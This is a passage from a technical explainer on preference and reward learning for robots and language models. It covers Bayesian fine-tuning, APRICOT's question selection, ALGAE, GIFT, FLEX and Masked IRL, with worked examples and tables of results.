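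In another test, the language models rated the customer's preference for each feature, and an ordinary program then chose the flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly, which is one reason to use a language model for individual terms in Bayes' rule and leave the arithmetic to other software.

When 500 people chose flights according to their own preferences, the untrained language models now did well from the start, though they still did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good early performance to people's predictable tastes, such as liking cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, says that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a model has a useful prior but hardly revises it, so it keeps giving poor recommendations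 to a customer with unusual tastes, however often they correct it.

Training can fix much of this. Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models to imitate the exact program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. Their accuracy after five rounds with simulated customers rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the correct answers instead gave 53–62%. The models trained to imitate the program also did better on hotel bookings and online shopping, which they had not seen in training.

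With human customers, the imitators even beat the exact program. The exact program gives zero probability to any reward under which the customer's choice was not the best one, but people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. One careless click can therefore permanently eliminate a customer's true reward. This is probably part of the reason the exact program did worse, and it shows that ruling out rewards entirely is risky with demonstrations too.

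A model trained to imitate the exact program might give the right recommendations without tracking probabilities. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* by examining the internals of one such model. They could read approximate probabilities for the customer's preferences from its middle layers, and changing the preferences encoded there partly changed its recommendations. The model agreed with the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers, and when it disagreed, it usually favoured the program's second choice. The model trained on correct answers also encoded information about the customer's preferences, but used it less.

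### Choosing from a list and asking the user

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest case of selection from an explicit list. Its robot puts groceries in a fridge after seeing two demonstrations of how the owner does it. The candidate rewards are written in English, for example "fruit on the left side of the top shelf". A plan's reward under a candidate is the share of items it puts in the places that candidate specifies, and a language model judges this share.

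1. A language model proposes candidates until it has five that fit both demonstrations completely. Each starts with a probability of 1/5, so the model decides what is on the list but does not favour any item on it.
2. The robot makes a plan for each candidate and looks for one that is acceptable under all of them. A plan's disadvantage under a candidate is the reward it gives up compared with the best plan for that candidate. The robot averages these losses, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, and acts if some plan has an average of 0.07 or less.
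3. If no plan passes, the robot asks a yes-or-no question. A language model has already written two questions for each pair of candidates, which makes 20 in all. Another language model has played the owner under each candidate and estimated how likely a "yes" would be. The robot picks the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most.
4. The robot updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and returns to the second step.

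In the cup example, a robot using this method would ask no questions in the original scene, because the curve is best under all three candidate rewards. In the scene with the laptop and the person on opposite sides, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the candidates are equally probable, path A loses 1 when the person reward is true and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 0.33. Path B has the same average loss, so the robot has to ask.

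Information gain is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question can provide at most one. "Do you want me to keep away from the laptop?" separates the person reward from the other two and provides 0.92 bits. "Would you like the coffee hot?" provides none, because a yes is equally likely under every candidate. If the owner says yes to the laptop question, the laptop reward and the mixed reward both remain, but path A is optimal under both, so the robot can stop asking without knowing which is true.

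The test can fail if its probabilities are wrong. With the mistaken prior of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, path B has an average loss of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the robot would take the wrong path without asking. Starting with equal probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do, prevents this error but makes the robot ask some extra questions.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated fridge tasks, with a language model playing the owner. The method found the right preference, or one leading to an equally good plan, in 58% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that summarised the demonstrations without asking questions got 35%. One that ran the whole conversation by itself got 39% and asked more than three times as many questions as the method. The most informative comparison is with a language model that had the same five candidates but decided what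 to ask, when to stop and which candidate to choose. It got 43% and asked nearly twice as many questions as the method, so the explicit calculation appears to have helped. Each method ran only once per task.

In 11 of the 42 failures, the true preference was not among the candidates, so no answer could have led the robot to it. In another 9, the simulated owner answered a question incorrectly, which is a fault of the test rather than the method. In 6, the language model misjudged how an owner would answer. In 8, it sorted food differently from the owner, for example by treating tomatoes as fruit. The remaining 8 came from errors in scoring plans or reading the demonstrations. Because answers were unreliable, asking too many questions lowered accuracy on the more complicated preferences.

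Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the robot can lose, assuming that one of the candidates is equivalent to the true preference. Even then, with five candidates and a threshold of 0.07, the limit allows a loss of 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, which could mean that about a third of the groceries end up in the wrong place. Any planner errors and any mismatch between that candidate and the true preference raise the limit.

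The reported accuracy with a real robot and fridge is 56% over nine scenarios, but the results listed for each scenario show six correct, or 67%. The robot asked no questions in two of the three scenarios listed as wrong. It needs nearly ten minutes and about 140 calls to language models before it can ask its first question, but then chooses each question almost instantly.

### Later systems that ask

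Many preferences are harder to list than the shelves of a fridge. *BED-LLM (2025)* applies information gain to taste in films, where each candidate is a paragraph describing a viewer. In tests with 200 viewers simulated by language models, its film recommendations got higher ratings than those of a language model that simply made up its own questions. Language models also gave the ratings, so the result is weak evidence about real audiences.

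Other researchers train the language model to ask better questions instead of calculating each question's value. *ADAPT (2025)* does this for household tasks, with a second language model that knows the user's preferences acting as the teacher. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for instance, a useful question would be about toppings. Without this training, the model tended to ask questions even when it had all the information it needed, and they were often irrelevant.

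CLIPR, the system in Hyk and Saisubramanian's *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), keeps a single list of rules instead of several weighted candidates. It looks at example tasks, asks about preferences that would affect the choice, and writes down rules such as "always serve drinks cold". If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask again. It accepts a revised list only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions made since the last revision. This protects good rules from one misleading answer, much as a prior does in Bayes' rule, but CLIPR has no probabilities for measuring how much confidence its rules deserve.

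On three sets of ambiguous household requests, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83.3%, 47.8% and 67.1% of the time. A method that asks open-ended questions and keeps the transcript instead of writing rules scored 64.0%, 33.8% and 60.3%. On the first set, a language model shown examples with the right answers scored 82.8%, almost as high as CLIPR. Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people. CLIPR did better than the other methods, and participants found it less effort than giving continual feedback. Their paper lists two other recent systems that stay closer to Bayes' rule. MAPLE keeps probabilities for preference functions built from concepts in language, and GOOD keeps them for goals written in ordinary language and refines them through dialogue.

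## Can a language model work out which features a demonstration is about?

A language model that evaluates whole candidate rewards has to consider every feature and every weight at once. An engineer can instead ask it only to name the features a reward may use, which already removes most of the candidates, and leave the weights to IRL.

Suppose the coffee cup passes ten objects instead of two, all on the same side of the route. As before, any weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrated curve equally well. If the reward can depend only on the distance to the laptop, the laptop's weight must be 1, so only one candidate remains. This restriction fixes the other nine weights at zero, and no later demonstration can change them.

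*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a list of features under-specified if it lacks one that matters to the person. Sometimes a poor fit shows that a feature is missing. If the only feature is the cup's height above the table, and both paths run at the same height, the curve has a probability of 0.5 whatever the weight. But a list with only the distance to the person fits the curve as well as one with only the distance to the laptop, so the robot can't detect a mistake from the fit.

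A list of features can also be too long. If the robot starts with ten weights of zero and fits them to the curve, they all grow at the same rate and end up at 0.1 each. Suppose the laptop is then on one side of the route and the other nine objects are on the other. A path that stays 3 units from the laptop and 1 unit from everything else has a reward of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The opposite path has a reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, so the robot carries the coffee close to the laptop even though the right feature was on its list.

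An engineer who lists the features by hand can easily forget one, such as the right height for watering a plant. Peng and colleagues used language models because the text these models learn from contains many human assumptions about what matters.

### Explaining the difference between two paths

Their method, ALGAE, uses contrastive explanation, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another. Much of the behaviour in a demonstration, such as ending at the goal, would appear in any sensible path. Comparing the demonstration with what the robot would have done leaves only the differences to explain.

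1. The robot starts with a few features, perhaps only the distance to the goal, and works out the best path under its current reward.
2. A language model receives the person's demonstration and the robot's path as lists of numbers. It also receives a description of the task, the positions of the objects and the names of the features already in use. The prompt labels the demonstration as correct and the robot's path as incorrect, and requests the one new feature that best explains the difference.
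3. The language model writes a short program that calculates this feature from the raw state, and the robot adds the feature to its list.
4. The robot refits all the weights to the demonstrations with maximum entropy IRL and finds its new best path. If this path is close enough to the demonstration, the robot stops. Otherwise it returns to the second step.

Ideally, the robot would find the features and weights that are jointly most probable given the demonstration. ALGAE simplifies this search by changing one while holding the other fixed, using the identity

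p(features, weights | demonstration) = p(features | weights, demonstration) × p(weights | demonstration)

When the weights are fixed, ALGAE treats the last term as a constant, so only the first term matters for choosing features. Nobody has a formula for that term, so ALGAE uses the language model's answer in its place. The answer is a single guess at a likely feature and may not be the most probable one. ALGAE gives the language model the robot's best path instead of the weights, because a path is easier for it to interpret.

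In the original cup scene, a robot trying only to reach the goal would take the straight path, while the person takes the curve. Comparing the paths rules out every feature that is the same on both, such as the cup's height. It does not show whether the laptop or the person explains the curve, since the curve is further from both. The prompt includes an instruction to pick the most likely object if several explanations are possible, so the language model uses its general knowledge to choose between them.

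The prompts also narrow the choice of features. For the grid worlds and the simulated robot arm, they require a feature that a program can compute from the robot's position relative to visible objects. The arm's prompt also mentions that the cup is fragile and might slip. A vaguer prompt might produce worse features.

### Tests with moved goals and objects

Peng and colleagues first tested ALGAE in three 5-by-5 grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or visit some water. Each grid also contained irrelevant objects, such as a ball. They then used a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. The simulation's state had 97 numbers at each of 21 time steps, and the simulated user had one of four preferences: keep the cup away from the laptop, keep it close to the table, keep it upright, or keep it away from the person. The language model was GPT-4o.

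After training, the researchers moved either the goal or the object that mattered. They measured normalised reward, the true reward of the robot's chosen path scaled from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). Each score covers five test scenes and three runs.

Four other methods served as comparisons. The first fitted a reward to the full state without choosing features. The second had the language model propose all the features at once from a description of the task, then fitted their weights to the demonstrations. The third had the language model write the entire reward, including the weights. The fourth picked a path at random.

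| Preference and change | ALGAE | Model-proposed features | Model-written reward | Full state | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, moved goal | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Laptop, moved object | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Table, moved goal | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Table, moved object | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Upright cup, moved goal | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
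| Upright cup, moved object | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Person, moved goal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Person, moved object | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The full-state reward averaged 0.37 across the eight rows, the same as choosing a path at random. With so many inputs and so few demonstrations, it learned almost nothing that carried over to the new scenes. ALGAE averaged 0.72. In the grid worlds, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while the two other methods that used a language model scored between 0.72 and 0.90.

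Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE outperformed the comparisons on all features, but for the preference about the person, the model-written reward did as well with a moved object and very slightly better with a moved goal. Some of ALGAE's other advantages are also uncertain, though the laptop results are much clearer. For the table preference with a moved goal, the gap between ALGAE and the model-proposed features is about the size of their standard errors, which are 0.12 and 0.16.

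On the arm, the model-written reward averages 0.58 and the model-proposed features average 0.53, so fitting the weights to demonstrations didn't help when the list of features came from the task description alone. Peng and colleagues found that both methods tended to include many irrelevant features. A long list gives the fit more chances to put weight on the wrong feature, as in the example with ten objects, which may be why the demonstrations didn't help. ALGAE used the same language model and the same IRL, but added a feature only when the current list failed to explain the demonstration.

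Another experiment started with two features missing. In one grid these were the distances to water and to a dinosaur, and on the arm they were the laptop and the cup's orientation. ALGAE's reward rose with each round as it found the missing features, whereas the other methods could not revise their first attempt.

Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The tasks were to fetch a watering can, water a plant from the right height and carry away a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. A person steered the robot through three demonstrations of each task, and software identified the objects from the robot's camera images. ALGAE beat the model-written reward by more than it had in simulation. The model-written reward used the robot's position relative to every object in the room, which hurt its performance more when the room was cluttered. For safety, the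 researchers limited the robot to poses around safe zones, so these tests show less about how badly the robot could behave with a wrong feature.

### Knowing when to stop

The fourth step of ALGAE needs a way to decide whether two paths are close enough. In the simulations, the program measured the distance between them using the true features. If the simulated user cared only about the laptop, differences in height or in distance from the person didn't count.

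A real robot doesn't know the true features, since it is trying to find them. If it compared raw positions instead, it would treat every wobble in the person's hand as a difference to explain, and the list would grow too long. It would miss differences in any feature it lacked if it compared only the features it already had. The published scores come from a method that used the true features, so they may overstate how well a home robot would do.

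Peng and colleagues suggest that ideally a person would watch the robot and judge whether it is doing the right thing. That judgment would replace the true features, but it would not catch every mistake. If the language model names the person instead of the laptop in the original cup scene, the robot still takes the curve, so neither a human observer nor a test with the true features would catch the mistake.

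The robot could also ask about the feature itself. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system by much of the same team, in which the language model can question the person directly when it is unsure of its estimate. This helps only if the language model detects that there is more than one explanation.

### Matching new objects by intent

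Even a correct feature may be too narrow. A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop has no rule for a phone, although the demonstrator would presumably want to protect both. To address this, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates each new scene into terms the reward already covers.

First, a language model compares the person's demonstrations with reference paths through the same scenes, for example the shortest ones. It sees the values of named features along each path and describes the person's intent in a sentence, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot enters a new scene, the language model receives this sentence and matches each new object either to an object from training or to the label "distractor", meaning irrelevant. The robot then scores its possible paths as if the new objects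 were their training counterparts:

reward of a new path = learned reward of the translated path

If the robot trained with a laptop and now faces a phone and a wooden bowl, the phone replaces the laptop in the reward and the bowl is left out. The objects' positions stay the same, so the robot keeps the cup away from the phone, wherever it is, without having to learn anything new.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a robot arm: carrying a mug past things that water would damage, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. The backpack was meant to hold either art supplies or reading material, and the drawer either valuables or electronics. The abstract mentions over 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiments gives over 50 in total, split between training and testing.

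The researchers compared GIFT with methods that match objects by appearance or by the wording of their descriptions. These methods score the similarity of each pair of objects and accept a match if the score is above a threshold. They tested each method with a fixed threshold and with one chosen using the correct answers. In the last comparison, they used GPT-4o, the same language model as in GIFT, but did not tell it the inferred intent.

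The main measure was win rate, the share of trajectory pairs that the translated reward ranks in the same order as the true reward. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on packing the backpack and filling the drawer, and by 7% on the mug and the spill. Each scene had 250 trajectories, and Amin and colleagues averaged the results over three runs.

Some objects were chosen to be confusing. A toothbrush has a similar name to a paintbrush, and a broomstick looks a bit like one. Other objects fit several groups. For example, a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver could suggest either metal things or art supplies. Among these confusing objects, GIFT accepted fewer irrelevant ones and rejected fewer relevant ones.

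Changing the threshold wouldn't fix the simpler methods. Modelling clay is an art supply, but a toothbrush is more similar to a paintbrush in both appearance and wording, so any threshold low enough to include the clay also includes the toothbrush. It isn't surprising that methods based on names and looks did badly, since the researchers picked many of these objects because their names or looks were misleading. The language model that wasn't given the intent is a more useful comparison. It often classified relevant objects as distractors, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied information that general knowledge did not.

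Small-scale tests on a physical arm gave similar results. The *GIFT* project page lists what each method chose when the person wanted art supplies in the backpack. GIFT chose the modelling clay, the method based on appearance chose a dish scrubber, the one based on wording chose a toothbrush, and the language model that wasn't given the intent chose a salt shaker. When the person wanted reading material instead, GIFT left the art supply and packed a notebook.

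Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that translation can introduce. If the reward never changes by more than L for each unit of dissimilarity between two states, the total error along a path is at most L times the sum of the dissimilarities. But the language model judges the dissimilarity, and in practice it only answers yes or no. If it wrongly matches the toothbrush to the paintbrush, it treats their dissimilarity as zero, so the calculated limit on the error is also zero. The proof's assumption fails in that case, but the calculation would not reveal it.

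Describing the intent behind a demonstration also reintroduces the original ambiguity, because one demonstration can fit several intents. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies", which includes modelling clay and a sketchbook, and "set aside painting supplies", which leaves them out and includes an easel. Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer, and GIFT has no confidence measure for deciding when to ask for clarification. Their check on the inferred intents was fairly easy to pass, since it only tested whether the intents were worded more like the true intent than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects" was.

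### Letting the person correct the list

The person can say how general a feature should be. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) present FLEX, a system that edits a robot's list of features in response to comments in ordinary language and uses demonstrations to set the weights. They argue that demonstrations show a robot how to behave but not why, whereas people already have names for most features.

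FLEX can make three kinds of edit. To add a feature, a language model checks whether the comment mentions anything that the current list can't express, and it may answer that nothing is missing. To generalise, it first states the intent behind the comment and then replaces a narrow feature with a broader one, for example distance to a laptop with distance to electronic devices. To mask, it decides for each feature whether the reward still needs it. Lee and colleagues found that asking about one feature at a time gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list. Masks can also cover the raw numbers in the state, as in Masked IRL. The language model writes code for any new feature, and IRL fits the weights.

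The first test used 9-by-9 grid worlds, with seven scenarios covering every combination of the three edits. In the kitchen version, the person always says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the robot's starting features vary between scenarios. For example, if it starts with only the distances to the goal and the fridge, it should add the stove, broaden that feature to all sources of heat and mask the fridge.

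Lee and colleagues compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods, MFE and USF. MFE has the language model list every feature it can and then mask the irrelevant ones. USF has the model rewrite the whole feature list without instructions on what kinds of edit to make. The scores are normalised rewards.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
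| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The scenarios match FLEX's three edits, so a method that can only add features, such as ALGAE, was bound to do poorly in most of them. ALGAE got a perfect score where adding was enough. USF is a fairer comparison because it could make any edit, but its results were erratic, with 0.64 on the simplest scenario and 0.99 on a harder one. Splitting the task into separate questions seems to have made the language model more reliable. Andreea Bobu of MIT co-wrote the ALGAE, GIFT and FLEX papers, so this comparison is not an independent replication.

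Lee and colleagues also counted the errors for each type of edit separately. In 105 trials, adding failed 9 times, generalising 6 times and masking 4 times. If these errors were independent, about 17% of comments would lead to at least one wrong edit. Yet FLEX's rewards were close to perfect in most scenarios, so many errors probably did little harm. For instance, IRL can give an unnecessary feature a weight near zero.

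The second test used a simulated arm and sequences of five comments, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee version, the person wants to protect electronic devices.

1. Only a bowl is on the table, and the person mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. The robot adds the bowl to its list.
2. A laptop appears, and the person says not to spill on it. The robot adds the laptop.
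3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, so the bowl feature pulls the coffee towards the laptop. The person says to ignore the bowl, and the robot masks it.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. The robot keeps away from both and the person is satisfied, although the phone isn't on the robot's list.
5. The laptop is gone and the robot has no reason to avoid the phone. The person objects, and the robot broadens "laptop" to electronic devices.

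In the fourth stage, as in the original cup scene, the robot can behave correctly even when it has learned the wrong reward. In two similar sequences, the robot carried a lit candle past tissues and a bowling ball past a wineglass. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two comments on average and kept its high score as the objects changed. The other methods needed more comments and got worse as irrelevant features built up on their lists.

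Twelve people then tried FLEX, ALGAE and MFE for five comments each. They typed their comments while watching a simulated robot, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. On a seven-point scale, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour unchanged. They rated FLEX significantly higher than MFE only for understanding their intent. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly between FLEX and either of the other methods.

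The participants acted out preferences the researchers had given them and could see the path the robot was supposed to take. The study therefore tested whether FLEX can interpret people's wording more than whether people know what to correct. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues combined the typed comments with demonstrations experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of each sequence. No participant both corrected and demonstrated a task.

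Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX handles widely shared preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Some features are also hard to put into words, especially those of fast movements or soft objects.

The division between words and demonstrations also has a drawback. It suits a comment such as "stay away from my laptop", which names a feature but doesn't specify how long a detour is worth a few extra centimetres, because a demonstration shows that trade-off directly. But a comment such as "stay even further away from the laptop" is mostly about the weight, and FLEX ignores that part of the message. Older systems let words change the reward directly. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turned sentences into changes to a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. On tasks where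 the original planner had failed, one correction brought the success rate to 81% and two brought it to 93%.

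## How does masking stop a reward from using irrelevant details?

ALGAE and FLEX give the robot a list of features, and a language model writes a program for each new one. Masked IRL instead works directly on the numbers in the robot's state. A language model marks which numbers matter for an instruction, and training discourages the reward function from using the others. Hwang and colleagues released the method in November 2025 and published it at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference.

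### One reward function for many instructions

Masked IRL builds on language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), which Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, developed for simulated robots in houses. Ordinary IRL learns a separate reward function for each task or person. LC-RL trains one neural network that takes the instruction as an extra input, so the same state can get a high reward for "go to the cup" and a low one for "go to the bed". The maximum entropy rule becomes

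p(trajectory | instruction) ∝ exp(total reward given the instruction)

and training fits the network to the demonstrations for all the instructions together.

Fu and colleagues expected rewards to transfer to new places better than policies would. A reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can work in any house by detecting fruit bowls, whereas a policy has to follow a different route in each one. They tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with ten demonstrations per task. In each task, the robot had to go somewhere or move an object. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

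| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to copy optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward network trained on the true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In these tests, a planner with full knowledge of each house found the best route. When the robot had to learn by trial and error instead, LC-RL succeeded in 8.0% of tasks in new houses. Exploration was the main obstacle, since even the network trained on true rewards succeeded in only 9.2%. An extra signal to guide exploration raised that network's success rate to 57.5%, but LC-RL's to only 14.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that LC-RL's rewards contain small, meaningless variations, which mislead a robot that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

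LC-RL has to discover from the demonstrations alone which details each instruction makes irrelevant. The version that Hwang and colleagues use as their baseline could do this in principle. Its network computes two numbers from the instruction for each component of the state, then replaces the component with

scale × component + shift

If the scale is zero, the component has no effect on the reward. But the network gets no training signal for which scales should be zero.

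### Marking the relevant components

Masked IRL uses GPT-4o to identify which components of the state are relevant to an instruction. The state has 19 components: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. The prompt contains a description of the scene, a list of the components and the instruction. GPT-4o goes through the components one by one and then outputs a mask, with 1 for "pay attention" and 0 for "ignore". For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has six ones, for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and thirteen zeros.

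The prompt also contains some engineering knowledge. It recommends horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person. It also specifies which axis of the gripper points upwards, which helps the model find the rotation component that shows whether the cup is upright. A different robot or way of describing the state would need different hints.

*TransMASK* learns a mask from demonstrations without extra labels. The mask could remove details that vary at random, such as background clutter. It would not help in the original cup scene, where the demonstration gives no basis for keeping the laptop and dropping the person.

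Once the masks are ready, training proceeds as follows.

1. The program calculates the usual IRL loss, which is lower when the demonstrations are more probable under the reward.
2. It takes a state from a demonstration and adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one component marked 0, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. It calculates the reward again and records the size of the change. If moving the person's x coordinate changes the reward from 4.0 to 4.3, for example, the penalty is 0.3.
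4. It adds up these penalties over the masked components and the states to get the masking loss.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce the total loss:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

The number λ (lambda) determines how much weight the mask gets relative to the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues set it to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. After training, the network needs only the state and an instruction to calculate a reward, because it has learned from the masks which components to ignore.

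### What the penalty does to a simple reward

The effect is easiest to work out when the reward is a weighted sum of the components. Adding noise ε to component j changes the reward by wⱼ × ε, so the penalty is |wⱼ| × ε. The noise averages ½, which gives

expected masking loss per state = ½ × (sum of |wⱼ| over the masked components)

A penalty on the absolute size of weights, called a lasso, keeps a weight at exactly zero unless the data support it strongly enough. In maximum entropy IRL, that support is the gap between a component's average in the demonstrations and the average that the reward predicts without that component. If training averages both losses over the demonstrations, a masked weight stays at zero until the gap exceeds λ/2.

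In the cup example, the inputs are the two distances, and each path is a single state. The person says "stay away from my laptop", and the language model masks the distance to the person. All pairs of weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstration equally well, so the penalty decides between them. It is zero for the laptop reward (1, 0), λ/4 for (0.5, 0.5), and λ/2 for both (0, 1) and the odd reward (2, −1), so even a tiny λ selects the laptop reward.

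Suppose the language model masks the laptop by mistake. The robot sees two demonstrations. In the original scene, the person takes the curve. In the second, the laptop and the person are on opposite sides, and the person takes path A, far from the laptop. Distance from the laptop explains both choices, but distance from the person explains the first and counts against the second, so the best weight on distance from the person is zero. The weight on distance from the laptop depends on the strength of the mask.

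| Treatment of the wrongly masked laptop | Weight on the laptop | Probability of each demonstrated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, λ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Soft mask, λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Soft mask, λ = 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Soft mask, λ = 2 or more | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hard mask | 0 | 0.50 |

A hard mask replaces the component with zero before it reaches the network, so no demonstration can restore it. A soft mask allows for correction, but only if λ is small enough. (The values of λ in the table don't carry over to the robot, whose state has different units and many more components.)

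Whether more demonstrations help depends on how the program combines the two losses. The paper's formulas sum the IRL loss over all demonstrations but average the masking loss, so each extra demonstration weakens the mask's influence. With λ at 10, three demonstrations in each scene would be enough to give the laptop a positive weight. An earlier workshop paper by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, gives a training procedure that averages both losses. Repeating the same demonstrations then doesn't change the balance, and only a wider gap between the demonstrated and predicted averages can overcome the mask.

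The workshop paper also gives a formula that squares the change in reward, although its training procedure uses the absolute change. When the reward is a weighted sum, squaring penalises wⱼ² instead of |wⱼ|. This penalty is very weak near zero, so a wrongly masked component keeps some weight whenever the demonstrations support it. The drawback is that a correctly masked component also keeps some weight if it happens to match the demonstrations.

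### Earlier penalties on irrelevant inputs

Researchers used similar penalties in image recognition before anyone applied them to rewards. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked people to mark irrelevant inputs, then penalised the slope of the model's output with respect to those inputs, which is how fast the output changes when they change slightly. In one test, two rules separated the training images perfectly, one based on the corners and one based on the top row. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalised its use of the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

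Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty because even human annotations can be imprecise. They preferred penalising slopes to adding noise because adding noise means deciding which changes make sense for each type of data. But a slope describes the model only at a single point, and it is a poor training signal if it changes sharply nearby. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses this by penalising the largest slope it can find within a small range of changes to the irrelevant inputs. Masked IRL's noise also tests the reward away from the recorded state, but it samples changes at random instead of searching for the worst one.

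The workshop version of Masked IRL credits its masking loss to *Contextual Reliability* by Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), who studied inputs that matter only in some situations. A self-driving car should usually ignore a car braking in the next lane, but at a pedestrian crossing the braking may mean that someone is stepping out. Their method predicts which inputs matter in the current situation, then adds noise to the others or sets them to zero. They tested it on a simulated car that must climb a hill and sometimes gets a noisy reading of its own speed. The car's previous action is normally misleading but becomes useful when the reading is noisy. A policy that used the previous action only when it was relevant averaged a return of −139.5, compared with −170.4 for a policy that never used it and −194 for one that always did.

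Masked IRL is less flexible in this respect because GPT-4o writes the mask using only the instruction and a general description of the setup. The same instruction therefore produces the same mask for an open laptop and a closed one, even if the open one needs more protection.

### Details that survive a correct mask

A mask stops the reward from reading certain numbers, but the same information may be available elsewhere in the state. Suppose the laptop is at x = 2 in every training scene and the person says "keep away from me". A correct mask covers the laptop's coordinates but not the gripper's, because the robot needs its own position to judge the distance to the person. The network can still learn the reward

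distance between the gripper's x coordinate and 2

This reward is the distance to the laptop, with the laptop's position stored in the network as a fixed number. Adding noise to the laptop's coordinates doesn't change the reward, so the masking loss is zero. If someone then moves the laptop to x = 8, the robot still avoids the now-empty space at x = 2.

Moving the laptop between demonstrations helps only if it moves independently of the unmasked parts of the scene. If the laptop is always one unit to the right of the person, the network can compute its position from the person's coordinates, which are not masked. Masking therefore still requires varied scenes. Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of objects in simulation and 12 on the real robot, which should make this shortcut harder to learn.

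The noise is also limited because it changes the nine rotation components one at a time. The components depend on one another, so changing one alone produces an orientation that no real gripper can have, whereas a real turn changes several together. This doesn't matter for a reward that is a weighted sum, because the penalty pushes every masked weight towards zero. But a neural network might be insensitive to noise in each component separately and still respond to real rotations.

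### Tests on a simulated arm

Hwang and colleagues simulated users who cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where every weight is 0, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. They trained the networks on 40 of these preferences and used another 30 for testing.

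They compared five versions of the method: soft and hard masking, each tested with GPT-4o's masks and with true masks derived from the user's actual preference, and LC-RL, which used no masks. All five had the same network design, so differences in their results come from how they used the masks. Each network trained on up to ten demonstrations per preference, then briefly on the test preferences. The researchers then measured its win rate on new trajectories with new arrangements of objects. The simulation therefore shows how well a network learns a new preference with some further training, not how well it follows a new instruction without any.

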